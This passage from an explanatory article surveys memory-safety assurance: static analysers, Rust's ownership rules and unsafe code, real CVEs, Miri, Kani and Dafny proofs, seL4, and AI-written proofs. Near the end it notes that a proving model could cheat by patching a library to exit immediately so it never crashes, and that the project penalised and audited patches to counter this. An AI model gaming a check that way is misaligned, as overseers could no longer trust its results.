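The engineers had to deal with every alarm because Astrée continues after an alarm as if the error had not happened. On the original echo server, it would report the copy and then assume that n is at most 64. If the overflow changed another variable, Astrée could miss an error caused by that change. The guarantee is therefore complete only when no alarms remain.

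Astrée also covers only C programs without recursion or dynamic memory allocation (requesting memory while the program runs). A browser needs both, but flight software can do without them because it mostly repeats a fixed cycle of reading inputs, computing and writing outputs.

Analysers for general use usually give up some soundness instead. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* argues that this is normal practice, and that every realistic whole-program analyser its authors know of does so deliberately. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs any text as code. A sound analyser that can't determine the text would have to assume that `eval` may do anything, and the resulting false alarms would make the useful results hard to find. Many tools assume that it does nothing. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it covers most of a language soundly and skips a few features that experts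 know about.

This is a reasonable way to build a tool that finds bugs, but a clean report from a soundy analyser proves the absence of a class of flaws only in programs that don't use the features it skips. The manifesto acknowledges that nearly all large JavaScript programs use `eval`, one such feature. It recommends that researchers state what their tools leave out, but closing those gaps is harder. A 2024 study of Android analysers, presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA, found that no existing approach significantly improved soundness, including one built for Java's reflection, which lets a program choose what to call while it runs.

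*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested three widely used analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half from before a security fix and half from after. It counted a snapshot as flagged if the analyser reported anything relevant in the files the fix changed.

| Tool | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
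| Infer 1.2 (2024) | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer 1.3 (2026) | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

All the tools except the older Infer release flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code, so a warning gave almost no information about whether the known flaw was present. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, CodeQL warned about the same line before and after a fix, because the fix was elsewhere in the file. The warnings were not necessarily false, since a fixed file can contain other flaws.

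A lack of warnings was also hard to interpret. Semgrep reported success on every run, but in 79% of cases it logged that it had failed to parse some code or had run out of time. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend counting such degraded analyses separately.

Too many warnings can be as much of a problem as too few. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) examined CodeQL's results on 213 known Java vulnerabilities and classed 19,456 alerts from the ten noisiest queries as false positives. One response is to use a sound tool to dismiss false warnings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system that puts the suspect code in a small test program, or harness, and analyses it with Frama-C. The system drops a warning only if Frama-C establishes that the error cannot occur in the harness, and keeps it if the analysis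 is too imprecise or runs out of time. It can still drop a warning about a real error if the harness doesn't allow everything the real program can do to that code.

### Type checking as a static analysis

Most programmers use a static analyser every day without calling it one. A type checker assigns each expression a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the compiler rejects the program if the types don't fit together. It accepts the same bargain as interval analysis. This line of Rust would be harmless, because the second branch never runs, but the compiler rejects it:

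```rust
let x: u32 = if true { 1 } else { "one" };
```

Static analysis and type systems differ mainly in who deals with the false alarms, and when. An Airbus engineer investigates Astrée's alarms in a finished program, whereas a programmer gets a type error while writing the code and changes it until the compiler accepts it.

A language is type-sound if no program that passes its type checker can produce the errors its types are supposed to exclude. The usual proof establishes two properties. Progress means that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step that the language defines, and preservation means that the program is still well typed after that step. Together they imply that the program never reaches an undefined operation. One proof for the language covers every program the checker accepts, without anyone having to analyse them individually.

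Types can exclude flaws that have nothing to do with memory. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database query. Suppose the site looks up orders with this line:

```
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the query's condition always true and receives everyone's orders. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* and found 32 that look for this flaw. Many analysers look for such flaws by tracking whether a visitor's text can reach a query unchecked.

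A library can prevent the flaw with a separate type, `Query`. Only text that the programmer wrote in the source code can become a `Query`, and the function `run` accepts only a `Query` as its command, so the unsafe line above no longer compiles. Instead, the programmer writes a question mark where the name belongs, and `run` sends the name separately as a value, which the database never treats as part of the command.

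This also rules out some harmless programs, such as one that assembles a query from a fixed list of column names. As long as the library and the database keep values separate from commands, the programmer can't accidentally leave a page unprotected.

### Ownership and borrowing in Rust

Rust uses types to control which code can access memory. Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Passing a value to another function or thread generally transfers ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use of the old variable. Code can also borrow a value through a reference. At any moment, a value may have either many references that only read it or a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlive the value.

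The compiler rejects this program:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{first}");
```

The second line borrows `v` for reading, and the last line still uses that reference. In between, `push` needs to change `v`, which breaks the rule. A list without spare room has to move to a larger block of memory when it grows, and `first` would then point to memory that the program has already freed. A similar C++ program compiles. If the programmer had reserved room for a fourth number, nothing would move and the program would be safe, but Rust would still reject it.

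Ownership does not prevent out-of-bounds accesses, so Rust mostly relies on run-time checks to catch them. A direct translation of the original echo server into Rust would compile, but the tester's packet would fail a bounds check at the copy and stop the program. Flaw 1 would then let a stranger crash the server but not corrupt its memory.

*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave the first machine-checked proof that Rust's rules guarantee safety for a realistic part of the language. The standard proof method, progress and preservation, was not enough because it assumes that all code follows one fixed set of rules, and Rust's standard libraries contain unsafe code that breaks the ordinary rules.

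Jung and colleagues instead defined what each type guarantees about a value's behaviour, however its code is written. They proved that the ordinary typing rules uphold these guarantees and that a program that meets them never has undefined behaviour. For each library that contains unsafe code, the definition gives a condition that the library's developers have to prove. The team proved it for several important libraries, including `Mutex`, a lock that lets threads take turns with shared data. Others can add a library later without redoing the existing proofs.

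The theorem concerns λRust, a small language the team designed to capture Rust's central features. λRust omits traits, which describe operations that different types have in common, and simplifies how one thread's changes to memory become visible to other threads. The theorem does not cover `rustc`, the program that checks Rust code.

*Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, 2026) examines 30 reports from 2022 to 2025 in which the Rust compiler, `rustc`, appeared to accept programs it should reject. Some of the bugs break memory safety, and the interaction between traits and the lifetimes of references is one hard area. In August 2026, after almost four years of work, the Rust project switched on a new trait solver in its experimental builds. lcnr (2026) writes in *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* that removing the old solver will allow the project to fix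 "the remaining type system unsoundnesses". The bugs involve edge cases, so an honest programmer is unlikely to hit one by accident, but they are more worrying for someone who accepts code from strangers and treats successful compilation as proof that it is memory-safe.

### Flaw 2 in safe Rust

Even a perfect Rust compiler would accept the echo server's second flaw. This is a complete program, with no unsafe code:

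```rust
use std::net::UdpSocket;

fn main() -> std::io::Result<()> {
    let socket = UdpSocket::bind("0.0.0.0:7000")?;
    let mut input = [0u8; 256];
    loop {
        let (r, client) = socket.recv_from(&mut input)?;
        let n = input[0] as usize;
        if n <= 64 {
            socket.send_to(&input[1..n + 1], client)?;
        }
    }
}
```

The server owns `input`, lends it to `recv_from` for writing, then lends part of it to `send_to` for reading. The two loans never overlap, and every access is in bounds. But a client that sends the single byte 64 receives 64 bytes that earlier clients left in the buffer. The compiler warns that the program never uses `r`, which hints at the flaw, but renaming the variable `_r` silences the warning.

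Other memory-safe languages have the same gap. Arcieri compares the flaw to JetLeak, a Java flaw in which reused buffers exposed data from other connections. The Rust library lz4_flex leaked old data in 2026 because, according to OSV, it did not check that instructions in the compressed data to repeat earlier output pointed to output it had already written.

Rust can enforce the missing rule, but only if the programmer tells it where the packet ends. After receiving a packet, the server can define a view of the first r bytes with `let packet = &input[..r];` and use only `packet` from then on. A request for more bytes than the client sent is then out of bounds, and Rust's existing bounds check stops the program. A real server should reject the packet instead of stopping, but either way nothing leaks.

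### The evidence from Android

Google's Android developers have been writing more of their new code in Rust, which gives some evidence of its effect beyond small examples. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The number of these flaws has also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 by Google's count (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not fall merely because other flaws became more common.

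Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on one potential vulnerability found in roughly 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in an image library that Google fixed before release.

A rate based on one event is very uncertain. If flaws turn up independently at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding at least one flaw is 2.5% when the expected number is 0.025, and the chance of finding no more than one is 2.5% when the expected number is 5.57. Those expected numbers are the ends of a 95% confidence interval, and dividing them by 5 million lines gives about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even the upper end is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++, so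 the small sample does not change the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that both figures include only flaws that somebody has found. Researchers and attackers have had far longer to examine Android's C and C++, but that probably can't explain such a wide gap. If people had found only one in a hundred of the flaws in the Rust code, its true density would be 20 per million lines, still one-fiftieth of the density already found in C and C++.

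The comparison is also observational. The Rust code may do different work, and Vander Stoep notes that its unsafe parts receive extra scrutiny, so some of the difference may be due to review rather than the language. The figures predate the AI-assisted searches that uncovered hundreds of old flaws in Firefox in 2026. A similar search of Android's Rust code would test the estimate much better than another year with few reported flaws.

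Using Rust seems to have caused Google little difficulty. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than similar C++ changes, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

In the same data, more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities were not memory-safety flaws, so memory safety alone would not have prevented them. A program can follow every rule of Rust and still contain a logic error, such as printing a secret. The security company NCC Group showed this with a Linux driver that still revealed kernel addresses, which help attackers, after it was translated into Rust. The code that printed the addresses needed no unsafe block.

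Authorisation flaws are another such class. The `Query` type would accept a request for message 4,017 from a customer who has no right to read it. Cryptographic misuse is a third. A program can have correct types and array bounds throughout and still encrypt two messages with a number that must never be used twice.

Static analysers offer little coverage of some of these classes. Hermann and colleagues counted 126 cases of an analyser covering a memory-safety weakness, against 15 for encryption and 7 for randomness. Part of the reason is probably that every array has a length, so a tool can derive the rule for each access from the program itself, whereas ordinary code does not specify which customer may read which message.

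Programmers can put some of this information into types. For instance, the function that returns a message could require that message's `Permission` value, which only the access check can create. The compiler would then guarantee that the function never returns a message without a check, but the check could still grant permission to the wrong people.

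## Unsafe code inside memory-safe languages

The Rust version of the echo server has no unsafe code of its own, but it relies on unsafe code in Rust's standard library to receive packets. When the server calls `recv_from`, the library calls an operating-system function that takes an address and a length and writes to that memory. The Rust compiler cannot check what the operating system does there, so a programmer has to vouch that the call is safe.

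Practical memory-safe languages all need an exit of this kind. Calls into C libraries need one, and so does a driver that controls a device by writing to fixed addresses that belong to no Rust value. Some data structures also don't fit the ownership rules. In a doubly linked list, each item stores the addresses of the items before and after it, so an item's two neighbours both point to it and neither is its sole owner. Programmers sometimes use an exit just for speed, for example to skip a bounds check in a loop that runs many times when they are sure the index is in range.

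### What the keyword permits

Rust's exit is the keyword `unsafe`. Cook, Delmas and colleagues, in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, list five operations that it makes available:

- following a raw pointer, which is an address without the guarantees of a reference
- calling a function that its author has marked unsafe
- using a global variable that the program can change
- implementing an unsafe trait, which makes a promise the compiler cannot check, such as that threads can safely share a type
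- reading a field of a union, whose fields all occupy the same memory

The compiler's other checks still apply inside an unsafe block. `v[i]` still has its bounds check, and the compiler would still reject the earlier program that calls `push` on a list while a reference to its first number is in use.

The `unsafe` keyword also doesn't make undefined behaviour acceptable. The language sets no limits on such behaviour because the compiler assumes it never happens. According to Rust's *Behavior considered undefined*, programmers who write unsafe code must ensure that no safe code using it can trigger undefined behaviour. Unsafe code that meets this condition is sound. It is unsound if any safe caller could trigger undefined behaviour through it, even if nobody has written that caller.

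Soundness is therefore another claim about every case, so tests cannot establish it. Microsoft's *Safety Guidelines* for Rust allow exceptions to most of their rules, but not to the rule that code must be sound. If a programmer cannot make an interface sound, they must mark its functions unsafe and document what callers have to do.

### Why the marked lines are not enough

Suppose a programmer wraps the echo server's reply buffer in a type of its own and skips Rust's bounds check for speed:

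```rust
pub struct Reply {
    bytes: [u8; 64],
    len: usize,          // must never exceed 64
}

impl Reply {
    pub fn set_len(&mut self, n: u8) {
        self.len = n as usize;
    }
    pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> u8 {
        assert!(i < self.len);
        unsafe { *self.bytes.get_unchecked(i) }
    }
}
```

The mistake is in `set_len`, which has no unsafe code and doesn't enforce the limit of 64. A caller can set the length to 100 and ask for byte 80, and the program then reads outside the array. A reviewer who reads only the unsafe line and the check above it will miss the mistake.

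The programmer could add the missing check to `set_len`. Alternatively, they could remove `pub`, so that only code in the same module can call it, and confirm that every call passes at most 64. Both repairs work because the field `len` is private, so code outside the module cannot change it directly. Rust's *Working with Unsafe* makes this point about the standard list type, `Vec`, and concludes that a module with private fields is generally the only reliable way to limit the scope of unsafe code. A reviewer has to read the whole module, but not the programs that use it.

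If the module is unsound, however, the damage can appear anywhere. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an unsafe block wrongly declares a byte of memory initialised and reads it as a whole number x. The next line, in safe code, asserts that x is less than, equal to or greater than zero. With one version of the compiler, that assertion failed. Moving a later print statement up one line made the failure disappear.

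### An overflow in Android and a race in Linux

The buffer overflow that Google found in Android's Rust code was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for AVIF images. The overflow ran into one of the inaccessible pages that the Scudo allocator puts next to large blocks of memory, and the program crashed before the overflow could reach another object. Vander Stoep writes that this made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped Google find it. The overflow was certain to hit the page because it was linear, meaning that it wrote one byte after another. A write that jumped further could have skipped the page.

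Google fixed the flaw before any public release, but gave it the identifier CVE-2025-48530 so that the patch would get high priority. Not every Android device uses Scudo. The crash reports did not show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Google has since corrected the reports.

CVE-2025-68260, the first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel, followed in December 2025. It affects the Rust version of Binder, which Android processes use to communicate. A Binder node is an object that other processes can refer to, and each node has a "death list" of requests to be notified when it dies. The list is doubly linked, so removing an item means changing the addresses stored in its neighbours. This is safe only if no other thread is changing them at the same time.

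Rust programmers usually justify an unsafe block in a comment. Here the comment argued that an item never enters the death list of any node but its owner, "so it is either in this death list or in no death list". In both cases, a thread that has locked the node's list can safely remove the item. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) describes how this reasoning failed:

1. One thread, in a function called `Node::release`, locks the node's list, moves all its items to a temporary list and unlocks the node.
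2. It starts going through the temporary list without a lock.
3. A second thread removes one of those items, on the assumption that it is still in the node's own list or in none.
4. Both threads change the same stored addresses at once and corrupt them, which can crash the kernel.

The comment's premise was true, since the items never entered another node's death list. But the author had not considered that they could be in a temporary list, which is not a node's death list. The developers fixed `Node::release` to take items directly off the original list, which made the comment true. As with `set_len`, the unsafe line depended on an assumption that code elsewhere in the module broke.

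The flaw affected Linux 6.18, and version 6.18.1 fixed it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) rates it medium. Since the kernel's developers assign CVE identifiers to nearly every bug fix, the identifier alone does not show that anyone could have used the race to take control of a machine.

### Misplaced trust in the standard library

Nearly every Rust program relies on the standard library, so an unsound function there matters more than one in a driver. On 9 November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced it had found several memory-safety bugs in the library with Hyenas, an AI-powered scanner. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) traces the bugs to three kinds of misplaced trust.

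Some unsafe code relied on other code not to panic. Rust panics in response to errors such as a failed bounds check, and it normally frees the program's values as it exits the running functions. Suppose a library function briefly holds two copies of a value that should have only one owner, and calls a user-supplied function while both copies exist. If the user-supplied function panics, the clean-up may free the same memory twice.

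Other code assumed that user-supplied implementations were correct. For example, a caller's code might report ten items and then supply eleven. A library that reserved space for ten and skipped the bounds check would write past the end of that space. The mistake is in the caller's code, but that code is safe Rust, so the library is unsound.

Bae's third pattern is trust in the underlying system. A library might ask the operating system to fill a buffer, then use the returned length without checking it against the buffer's size. Bae describes the first two patterns as familiar but still difficult, and bugs at the system boundary as newly tractable.

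In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) warns against comparing the languages by their number of CVEs, because in Rust a safe function that can be misused to corrupt memory counts as a library bug. C's `memcpy` writes past the end of a buffer whenever a caller passes too large a length, and nobody reports that as a vulnerability in `memcpy`. A safe Rust function that did the same would be unsound even if no existing program passed it a bad length.

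### How common unsafe code and its bugs are

In 2021, researchers used an analyser called Rudra to scan all of the roughly 43,000 packages then in Rust's public registry. It searched for a few error patterns in unsafe code, including the first two that Bae describes. The scan took six and a half hours and led the researchers to 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs. These bugs resulted in 76 CVEs and 112 entries in RustSec, Rust's database of security advisories, and made up more than half of the memory-safety bugs reported there since 2016. Two were in the standard library and one was in the compiler, so experts made these mistakes too.

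According to Vander Stoep, about 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 of 5 million lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as Google's C and C++ historically had, they would contain about 200, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests that, besides the extra scrutiny unsafe blocks receive, the difference may come from the Rust checks that still apply inside them and from interfaces that let a reviewer examine a module by itself.

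Cook and colleagues count roughly 34,000 functions in Rust's standard library. About 7,500 are marked unsafe, and another 3,000 are safe functions that use unsafe code internally. Together these make up nearly a third of the library's functions, so a program with no unsafe blocks of its own still runs a good deal of unsafe code. Developers have reported more than 74 soundness bugs in the library over three years.

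### Flaws that need no keyword

Compiler bugs like those Sim examined can also break a program's memory safety, even when all its libraries are sound. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find errors that cause no crash. In one, the model tries to prove informally that a program is correct, and each step it cannot prove suggests a bug. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that the work found several dozen problems in Rust's type safety.

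One of these was a five-line program in safe Rust. It takes a mutable reference to an element of a two-dimensional array, but the expression for the second index moves the inner array away and frees it. The compiler does not detect this, so the reference points to freed memory. The error had been in the compiler since April 2019, and the report of it was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar reports.

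In October 2026, the Rust user jsnell reported an even older hole on the Rust project's issue tracker, under the title *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains that a program can put a short-lived reference into a field declared to hold only long-lived data. Clean-up code that relies on the declaration can then keep the reference after the memory it points to is gone. The Rust project gives the bug high priority but notes that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code.

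Safe code can also bypass the language's protections. On Linux, a program can open the file `/proc/self/mem`, which represents its own memory, and write to it like any other file. Rust's documentation excludes this from its safety guarantee, which covers what a program does itself, not what the operating system does to it.

### Whether an exit voids the guarantee

Other memory-safe languages also let programmers bypass their protections. Java programs can call C through native methods, and the class `sun.misc.Unsafe` long gave libraries access to raw memory, though Java's maintainers are phasing that out. Go has the `unsafe` package for raw pointers and the cgo tool for calling C. A Go program can corrupt memory without either if two threads change certain variables at the same time without a lock. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, a programmer can attach a C function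 to a definition. Proofs then apply to the definition, but the compiled program runs the C function.

Some people conclude that Rust is not memory-safe at all. Sarnacki (2026), in *Memory Safety Absolutists*, attributes this view to Filip Pizlo, who wrote Fil-C, and to Andrew Kelley, who created the Zig language and has proposed an "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)" mode for it. Sarnacki finds much of this criticism disingenuous. *Does unsafe undermine Rust's guarantees* defends the usual meaning of "memory-safe" with the example of Ruby. A C extension can make a Ruby program write anywhere in memory, but people still call Ruby memory-safe because the fault lies in the extension, not the Ruby code.

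The critics are right about any particular program, since one unsound block can corrupt memory anywhere in it. But their standard would also stop Fil-C from counting as memory-safe, because it depends on its runtime and the kernel. Every memory-safety guarantee has a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee doesn't cover. For a Rust program, this includes the compiler, the operating system and every module that contains unsafe code, while for an ordinary C program it includes nearly every line that uses a pointer or an array.

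It is therefore more useful to ask how much code reviewers must trust and whether they can find it. The `unsafe` keyword helps with both, as long as reviewers read whole modules. In the Binder case, MITRE lists only one affected file, `node.rs`, so reviewing that file would at least have covered the faulty function.

Writing down assumptions may also help. In Anthropic's tests on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed, informal proofs found eight when the model had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 when it was given the rules the code should obey. The second figure is probably too high, because people who already know about a bug can choose a rule that points to it. Still, the results suggest that stated assumptions are much easier to check than unstated ones.

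### Bans, Miri and proofs

A programmer can ban unsafe code from a package with the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which *The Rustonomicon* (2019) recommends to anyone who wants a guarantee that they are writing only safe Rust. The Rust echo server would compile with this line. But the ban doesn't cover the standard library or other packages the program uses, and Vander Stoep considers a general ban unworkable for an operating system.

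Rust developers can check unsafe code with Miri, an interpreter that executes a program step by step instead of compiling it to machine code. Miri tracks which bytes the program has initialised and which block of memory each pointer may access, and it reports an error when the program breaks a rule. It therefore catches a stray access that lands in another valid object, which AddressSanitizer misses. If a program's behaviour doesn't vary from run to run, Miri can find all the undefined behaviour in a given execution, as Rust's developers currently understand the rules.

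One of its finds was in Rust's standard random-number package, where a comment justified reading numbers from unaligned addresses on the grounds that x86 processors allow it. Rust doesn't allow it even on those processors, and the compiler may rely on that rule when it optimises the program.

Jung and colleagues ran Miri on the tests of the 100,778 packages with the most recent downloads. Of the 59,136 that built and had tests, 51.8% passed completely, 7.8% showed undefined behaviour, and 21.7% needed operations that Miri doesn't support, often calls to C libraries. The 7.8% is not a vulnerability rate, because the error may be in a test or in another package, and an attacker may have no way to reach it. Miri doesn't support network sockets either, so it could not run the echo server. It was also 3,000 to 7,000 times slower than compiled code on a small benchmark, which makes it too slow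 for most fuzzing.

A proof can cover the executions that Miri never runs. Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation has run a contest with cash rewards for proving that standard-library functions have no undefined behaviour. Much of the work uses Kani, a tool that calls a function with symbols standing for all possible inputs and explores every path through it. Contributors wrote 725 Kani checks by hand in fifteen months. Cook and colleagues then built a tool that generated 16,748 checks, of which 11,970 succeeded.

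Most of the successes are for ordinary safe functions, and only 806 are for functions marked unsafe. For 622 of those, nobody had written down what callers must guarantee, so a success may mean only that Kani doesn't check the rule that makes the function dangerous. The most demanding proofs use another tool, VeriFast. One covers 19 functions of the library's doubly linked list and applies to lists of any length, though VeriFast doesn't yet check all of Rust's rules on mutable references.

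The contest had uncovered no new memory-safety vulnerabilities when Cook and colleagues wrote their paper. FORGE Lab's findings a few months later cast doubt on Cook and colleagues' interpretation that the library's existing tests work well. More likely, the automatic checks missed the places where such bugs occur. The tool skipped 9,635 generic functions, which work with types that the user supplies, and those are where a library most often depends on a user's code being correct. Many calls to code outside Rust also lacked a model that Kani could use. Kani doesn't detect data races, and nobody had completed the contest's two challenges on types that threads share, so a race like the one in Binder could still be present in the library.

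## Machine-checked proofs that a program meets a specification

VeriFast's proof about Rust's linked list applies to lists of any length. The computer scientist Tony Hoare published the method behind such proofs in 1969. A programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs (the precondition) and what will be true when it finishes (the postcondition). The proof must show that if the precondition holds at the start, the code runs without error and the postcondition holds at the end.

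Loops need one more statement, called a loop invariant, because the number of passes can vary and may be huge. The invariant is true before the first pass, and if it is true at the start of any pass, it is also true at the end of that pass. It is therefore true when the loop ends, however many passes there were.

### Proving the echo server's copy loop

In the programming language Dafny, these statements stand next to the code. This is the repaired echo server's copy in Dafny, with the arrays renamed because `in` is a Dafny keyword:

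```dafny
method Copy(packet: array<int>, reply: array<int>, n: int, r: int)
  requires packet.Length == 256 && reply.Length == 64
  requires 0 <= n <= 64 && n + 1 <= r <= 256
  modifies reply
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> reply[j] == packet[1 + j]
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> reply[j] == packet[1 + j]
  {
    assert 1 + i < r;   // this byte belongs to the current packet
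    reply[i] := packet[1 + i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition, and the server's two length checks guarantee the limits on n. The `ensures` line is the postcondition. To prove the method correct, someone has to show six things, known as proof obligations:

1. The invariants hold at the start. Here i is 0, n is at least 0, and the second invariant covers no bytes yet.
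2. Every access is in bounds. Inside the loop i < n and n ≤ 64, so i is at most 63, the last index of `reply`. The read is at index 64 or lower, and `packet` ends at 255.
3. Every byte read belongs to the current packet. Since i < n, 1 + i is at most n, which is less than r.
4. Each pass preserves the invariants. If i < n, then i + 1 ≤ n, and the pass has copied one more byte correctly.
5. The loop ends, because n − i drops by 1 on each pass and never goes below 0.
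6. The postcondition follows. The loop stops when i < n is false, and since i ≤ n, i must equal n. The second invariant is then the same as the postcondition.

The proof doesn't depend on the values of the bytes or on earlier packets, so it covers every sequence of packets. But only the third obligation excludes flaw 2, the leak of old data. If the programmer deletes the `assert` line and the condition n + 1 ≤ r, Dafny still accepts the method. Even the leaking server satisfies the postcondition, because its reply matches what was in the buffer.

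A programmer could not prove that the faulty C check, n ≤ r − 1, is correct if the proof models C's arithmetic. The proof would have to establish that passing the check implies n + 1 ≤ r, which is false for the empty packet.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny turns each obligation into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the second obligation, the solver looks for numbers with i < n, n ≤ 64 and i ≥ 64. It proves that none exist, so the write is always in bounds. Verus does the same for Rust programs. The programmer writes the specification and the invariants, and the solver checks the obligations.

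Sometimes the solver stops without an answer, and whether this happens can depend on details unrelated to the claim. Leonardo de Moura created Z3, a leading solver, and later started Lean. Slides from Lean (2026) report that Z3 found thousands of defects at Microsoft, but that minor edits to the code broke proofs about whole programs.

In a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof step by step and uses automation for the routine parts. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the complete derivation. This takes far more writing than using a solver, but the author can prove claims that no solver would prove alone, and can see which step failed. The kernel also rejects a bad derivation if the automation has a bug, whereas a bug in a solver can make a false claim pass as proved.

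### Finding an invariant and checking one

Suppose the copy loop uses two counters. `src` starts at 1, `dst` starts at 0, and each pass copies `packet[src]` to `reply[dst]` and adds 1 to both, as long as `dst < n`. An obvious invariant for the read is `src ≤ 255`. It is true in every run, but the proof fails because the invariant doesn't rule out a pass that starts with `src = 255` and ends with `src = 256`. Adding `src = dst + 1` to the invariant fixes the proof, since `dst < n` then keeps `src` at 64 or below during the copy.

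The invariant for a three-line loop is easy to find. In a real library, an invariant may have to describe linked structures in memory and which function is responsible for which buffer. No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program. The proof checker's kernel never has to search for one, because each step of the proof it checks specifies the rule used and what the step follows from.

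It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof, just as it doesn't matter who found a witness. This suits AI models, which make many mistakes but can easily try again. A failed attempt uses computing time but can't establish a false result, as long as the trusted computing base is correct.

### What the checker takes on trust

For a proof about a program, the trusted computing base usually contains:

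- the specification, including the preconditions
- a formal model of the programming language, or of the processor and the operating system
- the kernel, and the machine and software it runs on
- the compiler, if the proof is about source code

A proof about compiled machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the model of the processor still has to be right. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a Rocq proof, written largely by Claude, about the compiled image of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor that the proof relies on. The project also needed a good deal of human design, and the researchers' instructions to the AI agents were three times as long as the paper.

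Testing is useful alongside proof because it can compare the model a proof relies on with the code that actually runs. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and verifies proofs that accompany eBPF programs. Its developers had proved the checker sound, but the proof assumed that the behavior of the compiled C code matches their model of C. They ran the checker on about 64 million altered proof certificates, and it never crashed, hung or triggered a sanitizer. The same runs exposed five bugs in an older checker that had no soundness proof.

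The kernel of a proof assistant can accept a file that proves less than it appears to. In Lean, `axiom` adds an assumption without proof, and `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recommends listing the axioms behind a theorem, which takes one command. A person still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it means what its title suggests, because no command can check this.

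A proof may also be about something other than the program people run. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a Claude model describe a software kit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this as a way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show that the code is correct. A proof about a Lean description applies to the software only if the description is accurate.

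### seL4

For years the operating-system kernel seL4 was the benchmark for how much work such proofs take. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code implements an abstract specification, meaning that the kernel does only what the specification allows, whatever the programs running on it request. This rules out crashes, stray memory accesses and endless loops in the C code. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some start-up and assembly code were correct.

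*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that seL4 took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, so each person-year of proof covered about 435 lines. At that rate, verifying a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The developers also designed seL4 to be small and provable, while most software was written without proof in mind.

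### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Few libraries have a formal specification, but all of these had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz. A fuzz test, or harness, is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of a library's functions. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the project turned each harness into a theorem like this:

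1. The pipeline compiles the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, so that the errors they recognise end in a crash.
2. It combines the program's machine code with formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process.
3. It generates the claim that this program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the claim by hand.
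4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug instead, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new claim about the patched program.

The model can easily cheat at the fifth step by patching the library to exit immediately so that it never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

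According to each theorem, the compiled program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no failed assertion and no memory error that the sanitizers would catch. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. The theorem holds for every response the modelled operating system can give and every memory layout it can produce. The 64 MB limit is a setting, which the team could raise by regenerating the claim and repeating the proof.

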